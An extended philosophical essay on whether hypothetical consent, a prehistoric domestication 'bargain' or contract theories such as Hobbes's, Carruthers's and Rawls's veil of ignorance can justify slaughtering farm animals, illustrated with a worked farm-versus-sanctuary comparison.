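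Hypothetical consent cannot show that anyone may force you to comply. Stark writes, "Only actual consent sanctions coercion", which is why the gardener may not collect his $25. States may have other grounds for enforcing their laws, such as a natural duty to support just institutions, but an agreement that nobody made does not give them permission. She also argues that hypothetical agreement does not make people's compliance voluntary. A patient who undergoes surgery against her will has not had it voluntarily, even if she had good reasons to have it.

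Enoch reads Stark as holding that a person's hypothetical consent can affect her own reasons for acting but does not directly affect how others may treat her. Enoch thinks it can sometimes directly affect how others may treat her, as it does with the unconscious patient. If Stark is right, hypothetical consent gives the defender of a survival bargain very little support. The defender needs to show that a farmer may slaughter a sheep, and showing that the sheep has a reason to cooperate would not establish this, even if a sheep could act on such a reason.

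### What a sheep would have agreed to

Enoch's patients are adults whose values other people can find out. Gunderson (2008), in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, argues that hypothetical consent extends no further than such patients. We can sensibly ask what a formerly competent patient would have wanted, but someone who was never competent, or who will not be born for generations, has no values to consult. Other people can act in that person's best interests, but then consent "drops out of the picture". Gunderson also denies that we can presume consent to things everyone has reason to want, because someone might turn down greater intelligence, for example, to avoid other people's envy.

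The philosopher Christine Korsgaard applies hypothetical consent to animals. She follows Immanuel Kant, who held, as she explains him, that we treat someone as a mere means when we use her in a way to which she could not possibly consent. Among people, this rules out force and deception, because they leave the victim no chance to agree or refuse. The test is not much help with a cat, which can't give informed consent to any treatment, and which we may have to trick into a cage for its own good. In *Interacting with Animals*, Korsgaard (2011) therefore proposes that we may interact with animals in ways to which it is plausible that "they would consent if they could". She thinks this could allow people to keep them as companions, guards and rescue workers, and perhaps for wool, milk or eggs. She does not find it plausible that an animal would consent to die early so that someone could eat it.

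Hoel expected animals to vote the other way. The two are probably imagining different choices. Hoel's animals compare the farm with never being born, while Korsgaard's seem to compare an early death with living out a natural life. Nobody can ask an animal which comparison it would make. Korsgaard explains that the ways to which animals would consent are mutually beneficial and fair, and let an animal live something like its own sort of life. These standards are sensible, but one could apply them without mentioning consent, as we would expect from the Transitivity Argument.

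Suppose that a shepherd gives a ewe grazing, winter feed and protection from dogs. In return he shears her every summer, and he will have her slaughtered at six, although she could live to twelve. Whether she would have agreed depends on what we imagine changing about her so that she could answer. Enoch wrote about people, so applying his account to her is an inference that he might not accept.

We could imagine that she is informed but still a sheep. This is like telling the walker about the bridge, and sometimes it works. Suppose she is trotting towards a bog hidden under grass, and the shepherd drags her back by the fleece while she struggles. If she normally shies away from mud she can see, we need to imagine changing only one belief. It is fair to say that if she had known about this mud, her own fear would have made her turn back.

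The bargain is much harder to explain to her. She would have to learn that she is being fed in exchange for being killed in several years' time, and that she will go hungry if she refuses. She could not learn this from any sight or smell. She might bolt if she saw a slaughter, but she would be fleeing in fear rather than refusing an exchange, and going back to the trough the next morning would not mean she had accepted one. To understand the terms, she would need ideas about trade and the distant future that sheep presumably don't have. So we can use this supposition to work out what she would have done about the bog, but not what she would have said to the shepherd.

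We could instead imagine the ewe with a human mind. She could then understand the offer, but it is unclear whether the answer would still be hers. By contrast, doctors who imagine their patient awake imagine her with the mind she already has. Sebo (2019), in a review of Korsgaard's book *Fellow Creatures*, illustrates Korsgaard's view with his own dog. On this view, if the dog were altered until a human life suited it best, the result would be a different individual. By that reasoning, the ewe with a human mind is also a different individual, so her consent cannot stand in for the original ewe's.

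This claim about identity may be too strong. An infant gradually acquires an adult's mind, and most people think that the infant and the adult are the same individual. But even if the ewe survived the change, her answer would depend on wants she acquired with her new mind. She might find life in a field unbearable, but that would not be a reason to remove the real ewe from her field. Her answer would also depend on which human mind she was given. With one, she might accept slaughter to keep her lambs safe, and with another, she might follow a religion that forbids her to trade away her life. An unconscious patient's reasons are her own, so we need not care what they are, but whoever imagines the ewe with a human mind supplies her reasons and so decides her answer.

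A more careful defender might give the ewe the ability to calculate without changing what she wants. She would still care about grass, the company of her flock and not being frightened. Her answer would then depend on whether she has any interest in the grass she would eat at age eight. If she does, she should refuse slaughter at six whenever there is a way to avoid it. If she doesn't, she has no objection to slaughter at six or sooner. Korsgaard describes people who hold that animals live through a series of disconnected experiences, and who conclude that there is no special reason not to kill them painlessly. Imagining the calculating ewe can't show whether they are right, because we would need to know that already to work out what she would say.

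The remaining possibility is to leave the ewe as she is and appoint an ideal adviser who knows everything relevant and is entirely on her side. A human being's adviser can do more than judge what is good for her. The Christian Scientist's adviser might tell the doctors to withhold blood, even though survival would be good for her, because he speaks for her convictions. The ewe has no convictions about bargains or slaughter. Her adviser can ask how long and how well she would live and how frightened she would be at the end. A guardian asks the same questions when deciding in a being's best interests, and calling the answer her consent adds nothing. Gunderson reached the same conclusion about people who were never competent.

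The adviser can also consider this particular ewe's likes and dislikes. If one ewe comes up to be scratched and another panics when touched, an adviser who treated them differently would be responding to the animals themselves and not just to general knowledge about sheep. But none of these likes and dislikes is about being killed at age six.

The adviser's recommendation also depends on the alternatives. If the ewe will otherwise starve this winter, he might well accept slaughter at six. If the shepherd could afford to keep her until she was twelve, an adviser who cared only about her would insist on that. If the alternative is that the shepherd never breeds her, she does not yet exist when the choice is made, so the adviser has no one to represent.

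### Beings with no commitments to respect

Enoch's defence of hypothetical consent relies on endorsed commitments. The ewe wants things, but presumably she has no opinion about her own wants. If so, she has no deep commitments in Enoch's sense, and nobody can alienate her from them. People can still hurt her, frighten her and cut her life short, but those are wrongs of another kind. The value that hypothetical consent can serve seems to be missing in her case.

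Animals may have some sovereignty. Pepper and Healey argue that many animals have a right to make some decisions for themselves, provided that the decision matters enough to them and they are competent to make it. One of their examples is Esther, a house pig who likes rooting in the garden, playing with her toys and lying in the sun in the mornings. They think she has a significant interest in deciding when she plays and whether people groom her. If an animal has such a right, others may not override its choice on the ground that they know what is good for it. Pepper and Healey also think that this control can itself be part of a good life for an animal, in addition to the pleasures it brings.

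If they are right, the ewe has a small area of sovereignty, and Enoch holds that hypothetical consent can never stand in for sovereignty. Hypothetical consent could then serve only the other part of autonomy, which sheep lack. This is an inference from the two accounts together, and someone who rejects either need not accept it.

A defender of the bargain could try a looser idea of non-alienation. Enoch calls endorsement one natural way to understand it, which leaves room for others. Pepper and Healey say animals have "quasi-values", preferences that let them tell benefits from harms even though they can't examine those preferences as most humans can. Perhaps a strong and lasting attachment, such as a ewe's to her flock, is deep enough to deserve respect. If so, a shepherd who carries an injured ewe back to her flock could truthfully say he is treating her as she would want.

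That would give hypothetical consent a real but modest role with animals. It could cover rescue and feeding, and perhaps shearing if the heat bothers the ewe. It would not cover slaughter, because she must be alive to go on grazing with her flock. The defender may answer that a sudden, unsuspected death gives her nothing to object to, but having no chance to object does not amount to agreeing.

The same limits apply to a man whose cognitive disability is so profound that he has never been able to understand a deal. Doctors may treat his illness without his consent, for his own good. But if his brother needs a kidney, nobody can say whether the man would have been generous or selfish if he had had an ordinary adult mind. Losing a kidney would do the woman in the coma no good either, but taking hers was less objectionable because she had committed herself by telling people what she wanted to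 do. Neither the man nor the ewe has made such a commitment, so anyone who wants his kidney or her meat will need a different argument, perhaps that the man or the ewe has received something in return.

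## The view that domestication was a bargain

One popular version of that argument holds that some species gave up their freedom long ago in exchange for food and protection, and that the ewe lives on terms her ancestors accepted.

### From Lucretius to Pollan

In *De Rerum Natura* ("On the Nature of Things"), written in the first century BC, the Roman poet Lucretius asks why some kinds of animal survived and others died out. He says that courage protected lions, cunning protected foxes and speed protected stags, while people protected dogs, sheep, cattle and beasts of burden. These animals fled from predators and looked for peace and plentiful food, which people give them as a reward for being useful. Animals that could neither survive on their own nor be useful to people were prey for the others until they died out.

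The classicist Jo-Ann Shelton, in *Contracts with Animals*, notes that the Latin word for guardianship here, *tutela*, is also a legal term for a guardian's power over the affairs of someone too young or mentally incapacitated to protect himself. She reads the passage as a tacit agreement in which people promise animals a life free from fear, though not a long one. People break it when they ride horses into battle alongside bulls, boars and lions, exposing them to the dangers their ancestors had fled.

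Scholars disagree about whether slaughter was part of the exchange. Shelton includes meat among the things the animals provide. But Campbell (2008), in *‘And bright was the flame of their friendship’*, notes that Lucretius never mentions meat and leaves out pigs, which people keep mainly for meat. Lucretius followed the Greek philosopher Epicurus, who advised against eating meat. The oldest text cited for the bargain may therefore describe a trade in wool and labour. Lucretius also does not call the arrangement a pact, and Epicurus taught that nothing is just or unjust towards creatures that cannot make agreements.

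The journalist and amateur farmer Stephen Budiansky revived the idea in *The Covenant of the Wild* (1992). *Why Animals Came in from the Cold*, a review in First Things, summarises his view that animals chose us as much as we chose them. On this view, horses would be extinct if they had stayed wild, and even cattle raised for slaughter get the survival of their kind in return.

The best-known version is in *An Animal's Place* (2002), by the American food writer Michael Pollan. He writes that a few opportunistic species discovered "through Darwinian trial and error" that they did better in an alliance with humans than on their own. In his account, people gave the animals food and protection in exchange for milk, eggs and flesh. As evidence that the animals benefited, Pollan compares North America's 10,000 wolves with its 50 million dogs. He calls the bargain a great success from the animals'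 point of view, "at least until our own time".

### Selection without a decision

"Chose" and "discovered" are shorthand for natural selection here. Suppose that hunters leave bones outside their camp. Some wolves bolt at the smell of people, while others are slightly less fearful and stay to eat. The calmer wolves eat better and raise more pups, some of which inherit their calm. After enough generations, the animals around the camp are much tamer than their ancestors. Each wolf chose whether to approach the bones, but none chose to have its descendants become dogs, and the wolves that ran away were not turning down an offer.

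Budiansky and Pollan both know this, and both describe domestication as evolution. *Unravelling domestication* (Gillis, Dal Corso and colleagues, 2025) describes a proposal by some scientists to make the language match, by saying that mice evolved domestication traits rather than that ancient people domesticated them. The accompanying definition of domestication includes every organism whose evolution people have significantly altered, even rats and body lice. Lice have benefited from living with people, but nobody thinks this means they made an agreement with us.

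The evidence about how domestication began is patchy even for dogs. Marsh, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Dogs were widely distributed across western Eurasia during the Palaeolithic*, used DNA to identify a dog that died about 15,800 years ago in what is now Türkiye and another that died about 14,300 years ago in Britain. Some older bones that looked like dogs' turned out to come from extinct kinds of wolf. Nobody yet knows when or where domestication began. According to the Los Angeles Times' *New studies of old dogs help scientists understand where they came from* (2026), it is also unclear how the first dogs lived with people, although they may have stood guard or helped with hunting.

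*Rapid evolution of prehistoric dogs from wolves by natural and sexual selection* (Elzinga, Kulwicki and colleagues, 2025) describes three rival accounts of how wolves became dogs. People may have tamed wolves to help them hunt. They may have reared wolf pups and culled those that did not become tame. Or wolves may have started the process themselves by scavenging, the account closest to the bargain story. Critics of the scavenging account object that early camps produced too few scraps, that people would have killed bold wolves as a threat, and that there was too little time for natural selection to produce a dog.

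Elzinga and colleagues tested the last objection with a computer simulation. Each animal had an age, a sex and a score for its tolerance of humans, and every year it competed for either scraps or wild food. They simulated up to 15,000 years and concluded that lack of time is no reason to reject the scavenging account. They did not try to show that wolves became dogs this way.

Cats probably also came to people for food, in their case mice. The domestication of sheep, goats and cattle may instead have begun when people took control of wild herds, according to The Panda's Thumb's *Domesticated* (2015), a review of a book by Richard Francis. The archaeologist Melinda Zeder calls this the prey pathway, because it starts with animals that people already hunt. She distinguishes it from a commensal pathway, in which animals come to live off human settlements, and a directed pathway, in which people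 set out to domesticate a species. *Why Were Zebras Not Domesticated?* (2024) applies her scheme to hoofed animals.

If the prey pathway is right for sheep, their ancestors did not come to people to escape predators, because people were among those predators. The bargain story then fits sheep worst, and sheep are the kind of case its defenders most need it to fit. The prey pathway doesn't imply that domestication was a deliberate conquest, either. According to *Conceptualizing emergent animal farming and infectious diseases* (2025), most models have the earliest animal domestications emerging gradually, and at first without anyone intending them.

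### Palmer's comparison with the social contract

Social contract theories justify government by an agreement among the people it governs. In *The Idea of the Domesticated Animal Contract*, the philosopher Clare Palmer (1997) asks whether domestication resembles such an agreement. Her main example is the theory of the seventeenth-century English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, in which people without a government live in constant fear of one another. Being rational, they agree to obey a sovereign with absolute power, because only he can keep them safe.

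The first feature of a social contract is a move from one state to another, usually from nature to society. Domestication has this feature more clearly than Hobbes's story does, since animals certainly did move from the wild into human communities. Palmer adds that people can easily exaggerate how nasty life in the wild is, and that wild animals may have cultures of their own.

Domestic animals give up some freedom in exchange for protection, as people do in a social contract such as Hobbes's. But the animals lose more, because breeding has changed their bodies and behaviour, often so much that they could no longer survive alone.

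Domestication differs from a social contract because animals could not consent to it. The parties to a social contract are free and equal and understand what they are agreeing to, but no animal could understand the terms of domestication. Humans and animals were also unequal from the start, whereas Hobbes's sovereign gets his power from an agreement among equals.

Palmer considers whether animals could have consented tacitly. This fits Budiansky's account, in which animals came to people of their own accord, but it makes the contract depend on a disputed claim about prehistory. People can also easily read consent into an animal's behavior. Pollan describes how priests in ancient Greece sprinkled water on an animal's brow before sacrificing it, and took the shake of its head as a sign of assent.

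Hypothetical consent does not depend on what happened in prehistory. The philosopher Jan Narveson has proposed that animals might hypothetically consent to domestic life. But nobody could suppose that they would accept a deal that left them worse off, so Palmer turns to the last feature of a social contract, that everyone gains from it. She thinks different animals would have different contracts. A pet gives up its liberty for lifelong food and protection, while a farm animal gets them only until slaughter. The philosopher Peter Singer holds that a life of freedom is better than a farm animal's life. Budiansky answers that freedom from predators, starvation and parasites should not be dismissed casually. Palmer leaves the question open because the answer depends on how one weighs security against independence.

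Hobbes's own theory suggests a stricter verdict on slaughter. He allows a subject to disobey a sovereign who orders him to kill or wound himself, or not to resist an attacker, because people submit to a sovereign in order to stay alive. A protector who plans from the start to kill everyone he protects offers a quite different bargain.

For Palmer, the most striking difference is that animals cannot leave the arrangement. If Hobbes's sovereign can no longer protect his subjects, they may go back to fending for themselves. Domestic animals cannot do this unless they are able to live as feral animals. She concludes that both tacit and hypothetical consent are meaningless here, like the claim that a person consents to being human by being born.

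The objection that the animals had no real choice works well against tacit consent, since they are like Hume's passenger, who was carried aboard a ship asleep and could leave only by jumping into the sea. It works less well against hypothetical consent, because we can ask what someone would have chosen between options they never had. The greater difficulty for hypothetical consent is that a ewe who could weigh the options would no longer have a ewe's mind.

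Palmer's last, political objection is that talk of a contract suggests animals agreed to their position, and so makes human power over their lives, labour and even genes look legitimate. She draws on *The Sexual Contract* (1988), in which Carole Pateman accuses contract theorists of presenting subordination as freedom. Pateman describes a supposed bargain, uncomfortably close to Budiansky's, in which women gave men obedience, housework and the use of their bodies in exchange for food, shelter and protection.

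Palmer objects only to calling domestication a contract. She does not claim that domestication is wrong, and she allows that its benefits may outweigh its harms. The charge of domination does not by itself show that the contract idea is false, since an idea that suits the powerful may still be true. But if the animals never consented, as her earlier points suggest, the charge explains why the mistake is harmful.

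### Fifty million dogs

Pollan's comparison of wolves and dogs measures how well each has reproduced, not how well any dog lives. If a farmer replaces a hundred hens on grass with ten thousand in cages, there are a hundred times as many hens, but all of them may be miserable.

Pollan's own essay contains evidence against judging the bargain by the number of animals alive. He describes laying hens that spend their lives packed into wire cages with half a dozen others, and an industry that treats the death of about a tenth of them as a cost of production. If numbers were the right measure, the age of the battery cage would be the best time in history for chickens. Pollan makes an exception of "our own time" because he is judging the bargain by how the animals live.

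He defends taking the species' point of view. He says that Regan and Singer care only about individual animals, but that a species can surely have interests, such as survival, just as a nation or a corporation can. He adds that giving chickens a right to life would be the surest way to make them extinct. Palmer doubts that a species can be better or worse off. She asks whether we would think humanity was better off if aliens bred huge numbers of us for our fat, our docility and the size of our babies.

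Even if Pollan is right that domestication served the interests of species, a benefit to a species does not compensate the individual animals that are killed, as a bargain would require. A nation may gain from a war in which a conscript dies, but that gain does not compensate the conscript. Similarly, the survival of chickens may be a good thing, but it does not benefit the particular hen that a farmer kills.

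Another weakness of the comparison with wolves is that wolves are scarce in much of North America largely because people shot, trapped and poisoned them. If domestic animals seem fortunate beside wild ones partly because humans are so dangerous to wild ones, then humans, the stronger party in the bargain, are offering protection from a danger they helped create.

Pollan is more persuasive when he writes about individual animals. The hens he saw on a Virginia farm were in more danger from weasels than from boredom, and a sheep farmer told him that a bear will eat a nursing ewe alive. A fence plainly benefits an animal that a bear would otherwise attack. But most farm animals exist because farmers bred them, and whether being brought into existence benefits an animal is a separate question.

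### What ancestors can hand down

Even if the first domestic sheep had somehow understood the deal and accepted it, that would not settle how a farmer may treat a sheep today. Palmer cites the philosopher Jean Hampton, who made this point about governments: even if historians found the original social contract, it would not explain why anyone now has to keep it.

A peasant might accept serfdom during a famine, for himself and all his descendants, in return for grain. Perhaps he can bind himself, but he has no right to trade away his granddaughter's freedom, even though she would not exist if he had starved. The case for holding a ewe to a bargain is weaker still, because her ancestors accepted no terms at all, and the supposed terms have changed since. The first dogs may have got scraps and a place by the fire, but breeders have given some of their descendants deformed skeletons, a practice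 that Francis calls "unconscionable".

It is also unclear what the ewe is supposed to have inherited. Pacific Standard's *Do We Have a Contract With the Animals We Eat?* describes, with some scepticism, the usual version of the bargain, in which people must treat animals with respect, and animals must enjoy their lives and then become food without much protest. Animals cannot have such obligations, so the defender needs the ewe to have inherited a waiver instead, which would leave her with no complaint when the farmer kills her. But a ram could not waive her rights, just as the peasant could not waive his granddaughter's.

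Farmers can have duties to their animals without inheriting them from a bargain made when the animals were first domesticated. A farmer who breeds a lamb, fences it in and controls its only source of water has made it depend on him, so he owes it water.

### A metaphor for duties of care

The best reply to Palmer starts from those duties and gives up the claim that animals consented. The philosopher J. Baird Callicott, whom she also discusses, speaks only of "a kind of evolved and unspoken social contract". On this reading, the contract describes what people owe to animals they have made dependent, and only people can break it. Catherine and Raphaël Larrère, whose theory Campbell summarises, note that we think it wrong to abandon a domestic animal in the wild. They take this as evidence for the contract, because it suggests that we already recognise a duty to protect the animal.

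The idea of a bargain can restrain people as well as flatter them. The Christian Science Monitor's *A contract with animals* describes a compact under which people may use animals for food but must give them a good life. It quotes Bernard Rollin of Colorado State University, who says that farmers once did well only if their animals did. The Christian Century calls traditional husbandry a fair contract for the same reason. A farmer's self-interest protects animals well from hunger and disease when a sick animal costs him money, but it doesn't protect an animal once she is worth more dead.

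Writers who use the metaphor of a contract disagree about what it requires of people. For Budiansky, people break the contract if domestic animals have less shelter or protection than they would have had in the wild. A battery cage might meet that standard, since it shelters a hen and keeps predators out. First Things otherwise admired his book, but complained that his idea of responsibility had little content beyond accepting the course of evolution. Callicott's standard is stricter and would rule out the cage, because he thinks people break the contract when they turn a relationship with animals into an impersonal, mechanised process.

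"Contract" may be the wrong word for domestication. The Ecological Citizen's *The eight freedoms of farm animal wellbeing* (2025) objects that indifferent or hostile parties can make a contract, so the word leaves out care. Lucretius's word, guardianship, seems to fit better, because a guardian has duties to someone who could never have agreed to the arrangement.

A duty of care would allow a farmer to fence in his sheep, vaccinate them even if they struggle, and shear them before summer. It would probably also allow him to sell the wool. It would forbid him to abandon them, starve them or breed them for traits that cause them pain. It might even require him to kill a ewe in incurable pain.

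MacArthur Clark (2009), in *The Future of Animal Farming*, lists what animals have given people under the "ancient contract", from warmth and clothing to, ultimately, their lives. But a duty to look after a ewe is not normally a reason to kill her for meat when she is healthy. A defender can consistently reply that the duty only sets conditions on a use of animals that is permissible anyway, but then the contract does not help to show that the use is permissible.

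A duty of care to living animals also does not require anyone to breed more of them. A farmer who stopped breeding his sheep and looked after his last ewes until they died of old age would have done everything he owed them. But on Budiansky's version of the bargain, the animals' reward is the survival of their kind, and the farmer would have wrongly deprived them of it.

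## The view that fair rules are those chosen without knowing who one will be

A duty of care limits how a farmer may treat his ewe while she lives, but it does not show whether he may kill her for meat. Contract theories of morality hold that people ought to follow the rules that suitably placed parties would agree to, so whether he may kill her depends on what those rules allow. The difficulty is deciding who the parties are and whose interests they look after.

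### Leaving out those who cannot agree

In *Principal Doctrines*, Epicurus treats justice as a pact neither to harm nor to be harmed, so it excludes animals, as well as human tribes that could not or would not make such a pact. A tribe may understand a pact and still refuse it, so on his view intelligence alone does not protect anyone. It seems to follow that a stronger party who never offers a pact cannot act unjustly.

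Hobbes argues in *Of the First and Second Naturall Lawes, and of Contracts*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), that nobody can make a covenant with animals. They do not understand our speech, so they can neither accept a right from us nor transfer one to us, and a covenant needs acceptance on both sides. In a later chapter, on civil law, he says the law does not bind "natural fools, children, or madmen" because they, too, never had the power to make a covenant or understand its consequences. But if justice consists in keeping covenants, it is hard to see what protects them from everyone else.

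Hobbes would treat the villagers who trade away their elders quite differently from animals. He thinks a promise made out of fear is binding, so a prisoner who promises a ransom for his life has to pay it. The villagers could not get out of their deal by pleading that they would otherwise have starved. But they would keep the right to resist being killed, as subjects do even against their sovereign, so an elder who had signed the contract could still run away. Hobbes notes that armed men lead criminals to execution even though the criminals consented to the law that condemns them.

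Animals get nothing from an agreement of this kind. Reynolds (2014), in *Animal Ethics and Politics Beyond the Social Contract*, explains that Hobbes's bargainers give up the right to harm one another because each has more to lose from being attacked than to gain by attacking. People profit from using animals and have little to fear from them. A farmer still has a selfish reason to feed a cow that gives milk, but that reason ends when she stops giving it.

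In *The Animals Issue*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers defends a modern version of the exclusion. He accepts that most animals have beliefs and desires and can suffer, but denies that they are rational agents, meaning creatures that can govern their behaviour by universal rules and consider what would happen if most of a community adopted a given rule. For Carruthers, moral rules are those that rational agents would agree on. The agents may not appeal to moral beliefs when choosing the rules, because moral truths are supposed to result from the agreement. They would give rights to every rational agent, including any on Mars, but would have no reason to give them to animals.

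If Carruthers is right, nobody needs a survival bargain to justify farming, because the ewe has no rights to waive.

Infants and some people with profound cognitive disabilities are not rational agents either. Carruthers (1992), in *Contractualism and Animals*, gives two main arguments for protecting them, one of which concerns social stability. If your Mercedes is blocking the way out of a mine, a man trapped inside may wreck it to avoid a five-day wait, however much you love it. No parent could live with a rule that let him do the same to a child. The contractors know this, so they would give children and senile relatives rights of their own instead of protecting them only as somebody's property.

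Carruthers's other argument is that if only rational agents had rights, unscrupulous people could abuse the rule by moving the boundary again and again until it excluded anyone they disliked. They could do this because there is no sharp boundary between a baby and an adult, or between a person of low intelligence and one with a severe disability. The boundary between humans and other animals is much clearer. He does not think the stability argument extends to pets, because keeping them may not be universal among humans and people rarely love a pet as deeply as a relative.

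Norcross argues that contract theories fail to justify giving some humans more weight than animals with similar minds, and that the well-known versions beg the question against animals. The stability argument does protect infants, but for the odd reason that denying them rights would distress other people enough to destabilize society. Carruthers replies that the reason makes no difference to the result, since infants end up with the same standing as everyone else. He also has to explain why some societies allowed infanticide and remained stable. He says that traditional beliefs sustained those customs, and that the people were often close to starvation. Even if he is right, the argument still makes an orphan's rights depend on what other people can bear.

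Carruthers also explains the wrongness of cruelty indirectly. He imagines Astrid, an astronaut who has left Earth forever and uses her cat as a dartboard out of boredom. Nobody else will ever know. He thinks she acts wrongly because she shows a cruel character, which is bad because it is likely to lead to cruelty towards people. He accepts that this connection may hold only in some cultures. He says that someone who slowly strangles a dog to improve the meat is not displaying cruelty in a culture where people keep no pets and do not use animals to teach children kindness. That is hard to believe, because the dog suffers just as much.

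### Bringing animals behind the veil

Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, asks what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own talents, social position or plans in life. He calls this lack of knowledge the veil of ignorance and uses it to identify fair rules. The choosers still know general facts about economics and psychology, and each wants as much liberty, opportunity and wealth as possible. Because any of them might turn out to be a slave, each has a selfish reason to reject slavery.

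Rawls applies his principles to moral persons, meaning those capable of a conception of their own good and a sense of justice. An undeveloped capacity is enough, so infants qualify. He concedes that people who permanently lack the capacity "may present a difficulty", but sets the problem aside. He also says he gives no account of right conduct towards animals. Garner (2012) notes in *Much Ado About Nothing?* that Rawls does not rule out protecting animals from cruelty but places that concern outside justice.

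One could protect animals without changing who the choosers might be. Garner describes a proposal by David Richards in which the choosers know that people generally sympathise with animals, and so would protect animals in case they themselves turned out to care about them. The political philosopher Brian Barry doubted that this would achieve much, because the sympathy is far from universal and goes mostly to pets rather than to the animals people eat.

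VanDeVeer (1979), in *Of Beasts, Persons, and the Original Position*, proposes a larger change to Rawls's choice so that it can be used to settle conflicts between humans and animals. Choosers who knew they would be clever would favour clever people, so Rawls does not let them know. VanDeVeer argues that they should not know they will be moral persons either. They still need to reason well while they choose, but they need not assume they will be able to reason afterwards.

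Mark Rowlands similarly argues, as Liberto (2016) summarises him in *Species Membership and the Veil of Ignorance*, that consistency requires Rawls's choosers to be as ignorant of their species as they are of their wealth and natural talents, since being born human is as unearned as a gift for mathematics. Barry, in *Why Not Noah's Ark?*, also sees no reason in principle why the choosers could not represent all sentient beings.

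Carruthers objects that the veil should not hide species, because it is meant to hide only features that people widely agree are morally irrelevant, and most people think species matters. But most people in a society of slaveholders might have said the same about race, and the veil would be of little use if it could only confirm what a majority already believed. His deeper objection is that humans construct morality in order to live together, and that choosing on behalf of every species would leave us unable to explain where morality comes from or why we should care about it. This objection has force against anyone who shares his account of morality, but someone who uses the veil only to check a rule for bias does not need that account.

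He also warns that if animals have representatives, plants, mountains and ancient buildings could have them too. Liberto replies, convincingly, that a chooser who might turn out to be a flower has no reason to care whether anyone picks it, because it will make no difference to her as a flower, whereas a chooser who might be a hen has good reason to care about cages.

Liberto argues that choosers who did not know their species would reject Rawls's principles in favor of something closer to utilitarianism, the view that we should bring about as much welfare as possible. So even if animals belong behind the veil, the principles chosen there may not give them firm rights against being killed.

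### Trustees who object for others

In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contract theory, the parties know who they are, but they want to find principles that others with the same aim could not reasonably reject. A sheep cannot reject a principle, but Scanlon has suggested that a trustee could raise objections on behalf of a being that cannot raise its own.

A trustee can object for the ewe that slaughter at six would deprive her of six more years of grazing, without having to guess what she would say if she understood the shepherd's offer. The shepherd may object that he would lose his living under a ban, and a shopper may object that she would miss eating lamb. The trustee's objection looks stronger than the shopper's, but it may not be stronger than that of a family with nothing else to eat.

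Carruthers thinks that nobody would appoint trustees for animals without already believing that animals deserve protection, which is what the contract was supposed to establish. Barry asks why a monkey or a dog cannot have a representative if a day-old infant can. Carruthers would answer with his argument from stability, so the disagreement depends on whether that argument justifies treating the infant differently.

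Garner also describes Andrew Cohen's way of justifying trustees. If enough people refuse to cooperate with anyone who denies animals moral standing, everyone else has a reason to grant it. Garner objects that the animals' protection would then depend on how many people insisted on it, and for which species. Dogs would probably be well protected, but hens might not be.

### A farm and a sanctuary

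Suppose a piece of land can support either a farm or a sanctuary. The farm would raise 100 animals and kill them all early, giving each a life worth 10 to it. The sanctuary would keep 20 animals until they died naturally, giving each a life worth 40. Any number above zero means a life worth living. A chooser behind the veil knows all this but not which animal she will be.

| | Farm | Sanctuary |
|---|---|---|
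| Animals that live | 100 | 20 |
| Value of each life | 10 | 40 |
| Total value | 1,000 | 800 |
| Prospects of a chooser who is certain to exist | 10 | 40 |
| Prospects of a chooser who may be any of 100 possible animals | 10 | 8 |

If she is certain to exist, she chooses the sanctuary, where her life would be worth 40, over the farm, where it would be worth 10. If she may be any of 100 possible animals, she is certain to live under the farm but has only a 20 percent chance of living under the sanctuary. Counting never existing as zero, the sanctuary's expected value is 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 0 = 8, which is less than the farm's 10, so she chooses the farm.

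Imagining more possible animals does not change her choice. With 1,000 of them, she compares 1 with 0.8 and still chooses the farm, because she is in effect comparing the total value of the lives, whereas a chooser who is certain to exist compares the averages. The two would still disagree if each cared only about the worst position she could end up in. If never existing is not a position, the sanctuary is better, because the worst life there is worth 40 and the worst on the farm is worth 10. If never existing is a position worth zero, the farm is better, because one of 100 possible animals could end up with nothing under the sanctuary but with at least 10 under the farm. The verdict therefore depends on whether never existing counts as a loss.

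Rawls assumes that the choosers will exist because, he says, a gathering of "all actual or possible persons" would lack a clear sense and would no longer guide our intuitions naturally. His choosers know that they are all alive at the same time. But he was thinking about the institutions of human society, and his remark does not settle how to choose a rule about breeding animals.

McMahan's view that never existing cannot be worse for anyone supports the same assumption. If this view is right, the 80 animals that would exist only on the farm lose nothing when the landowner chooses the sanctuary. Assigning each of them a zero means imagining that they are waiting somewhere to exist and are disappointed when they don't.

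The reason to let the choosers be possible animals is that this rule determines who will exist. A chooser who knows that she will exist either way has no reason to care about those 80 animals, although each would have had a life that was good for it. She is like a citizen who votes on immigration knowing that she will be inside the border. The comparison is imperfect, because people outside the border exist and can be worse off for staying there. But McMahan himself thinks that creating someone can be good for that individual, and a defender of the farm can say that the zero represents only a missing good, not anyone's condition.

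Each assumption has implausible results in other cases. Suppose the land could instead hold 10,000 caged animals with lives worth only 0.11 each. The total would be 1,100, so a chooser who might be any of 10,000 possible animals would prefer the cages to both the farm and the sanctuary. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this kind of conclusion repugnant. A chooser who is certain to exist avoids it, but suppose that 20 animals have wretched lives worth −10 each. She would welcome a rule that added 80 more with lives worth −5, because her prospects would improve from −10 to −6, even though the rule would only create more misery.

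One could instead refuse to put any number on never existing. The sanctuary would then offer a 20 percent chance of a life worth 40 and an 80 percent chance of something that nobody can compare with it. The calculation would have no answer, so the veil would not favour either option.

The choice also depends on the numbers. Even a chooser who might never exist would prefer the sanctuary if it had room for more than 25 animals, or if conditions on the farm made each life there worth less than 8. And if the land could support 100 animals living out their natural lives, both choosers would prefer that to the farm. The case for the farm therefore holds only if killing the animals is what makes room, or pays, for so many of them.

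### Consent or a test of impartiality

The people behind Rawls's veil of ignorance do not actually agree to anything, so Dworkin's objection that a hypothetical contract is no contract applies to them. But Rawls does not rely on their consent in that way. He says that claiming they would choose a principle means claiming that reasoning under certain restrictions would lead to it. Since the choosers do not know how they differ, they cannot bargain, and one of them picked at random could decide for all. Any of us can reason as they do by proceeding as though we did not know our own place.

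This makes the veil a test of impartiality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* traces the idea of a moral point of view back to Hume's "judicious spectator", and a spectator is not a party to a contract. Enoch's Transitivity Argument also counts against treating the veil as consent, because the choosers are rational by design.

As a test of impartiality, the veil of ignorance has one advantage over asking what the ewe would have agreed to, because nobody has to imagine her with a human mind. The chooser can reason as a human about how well a sheep's life would go for the sheep under each rule.

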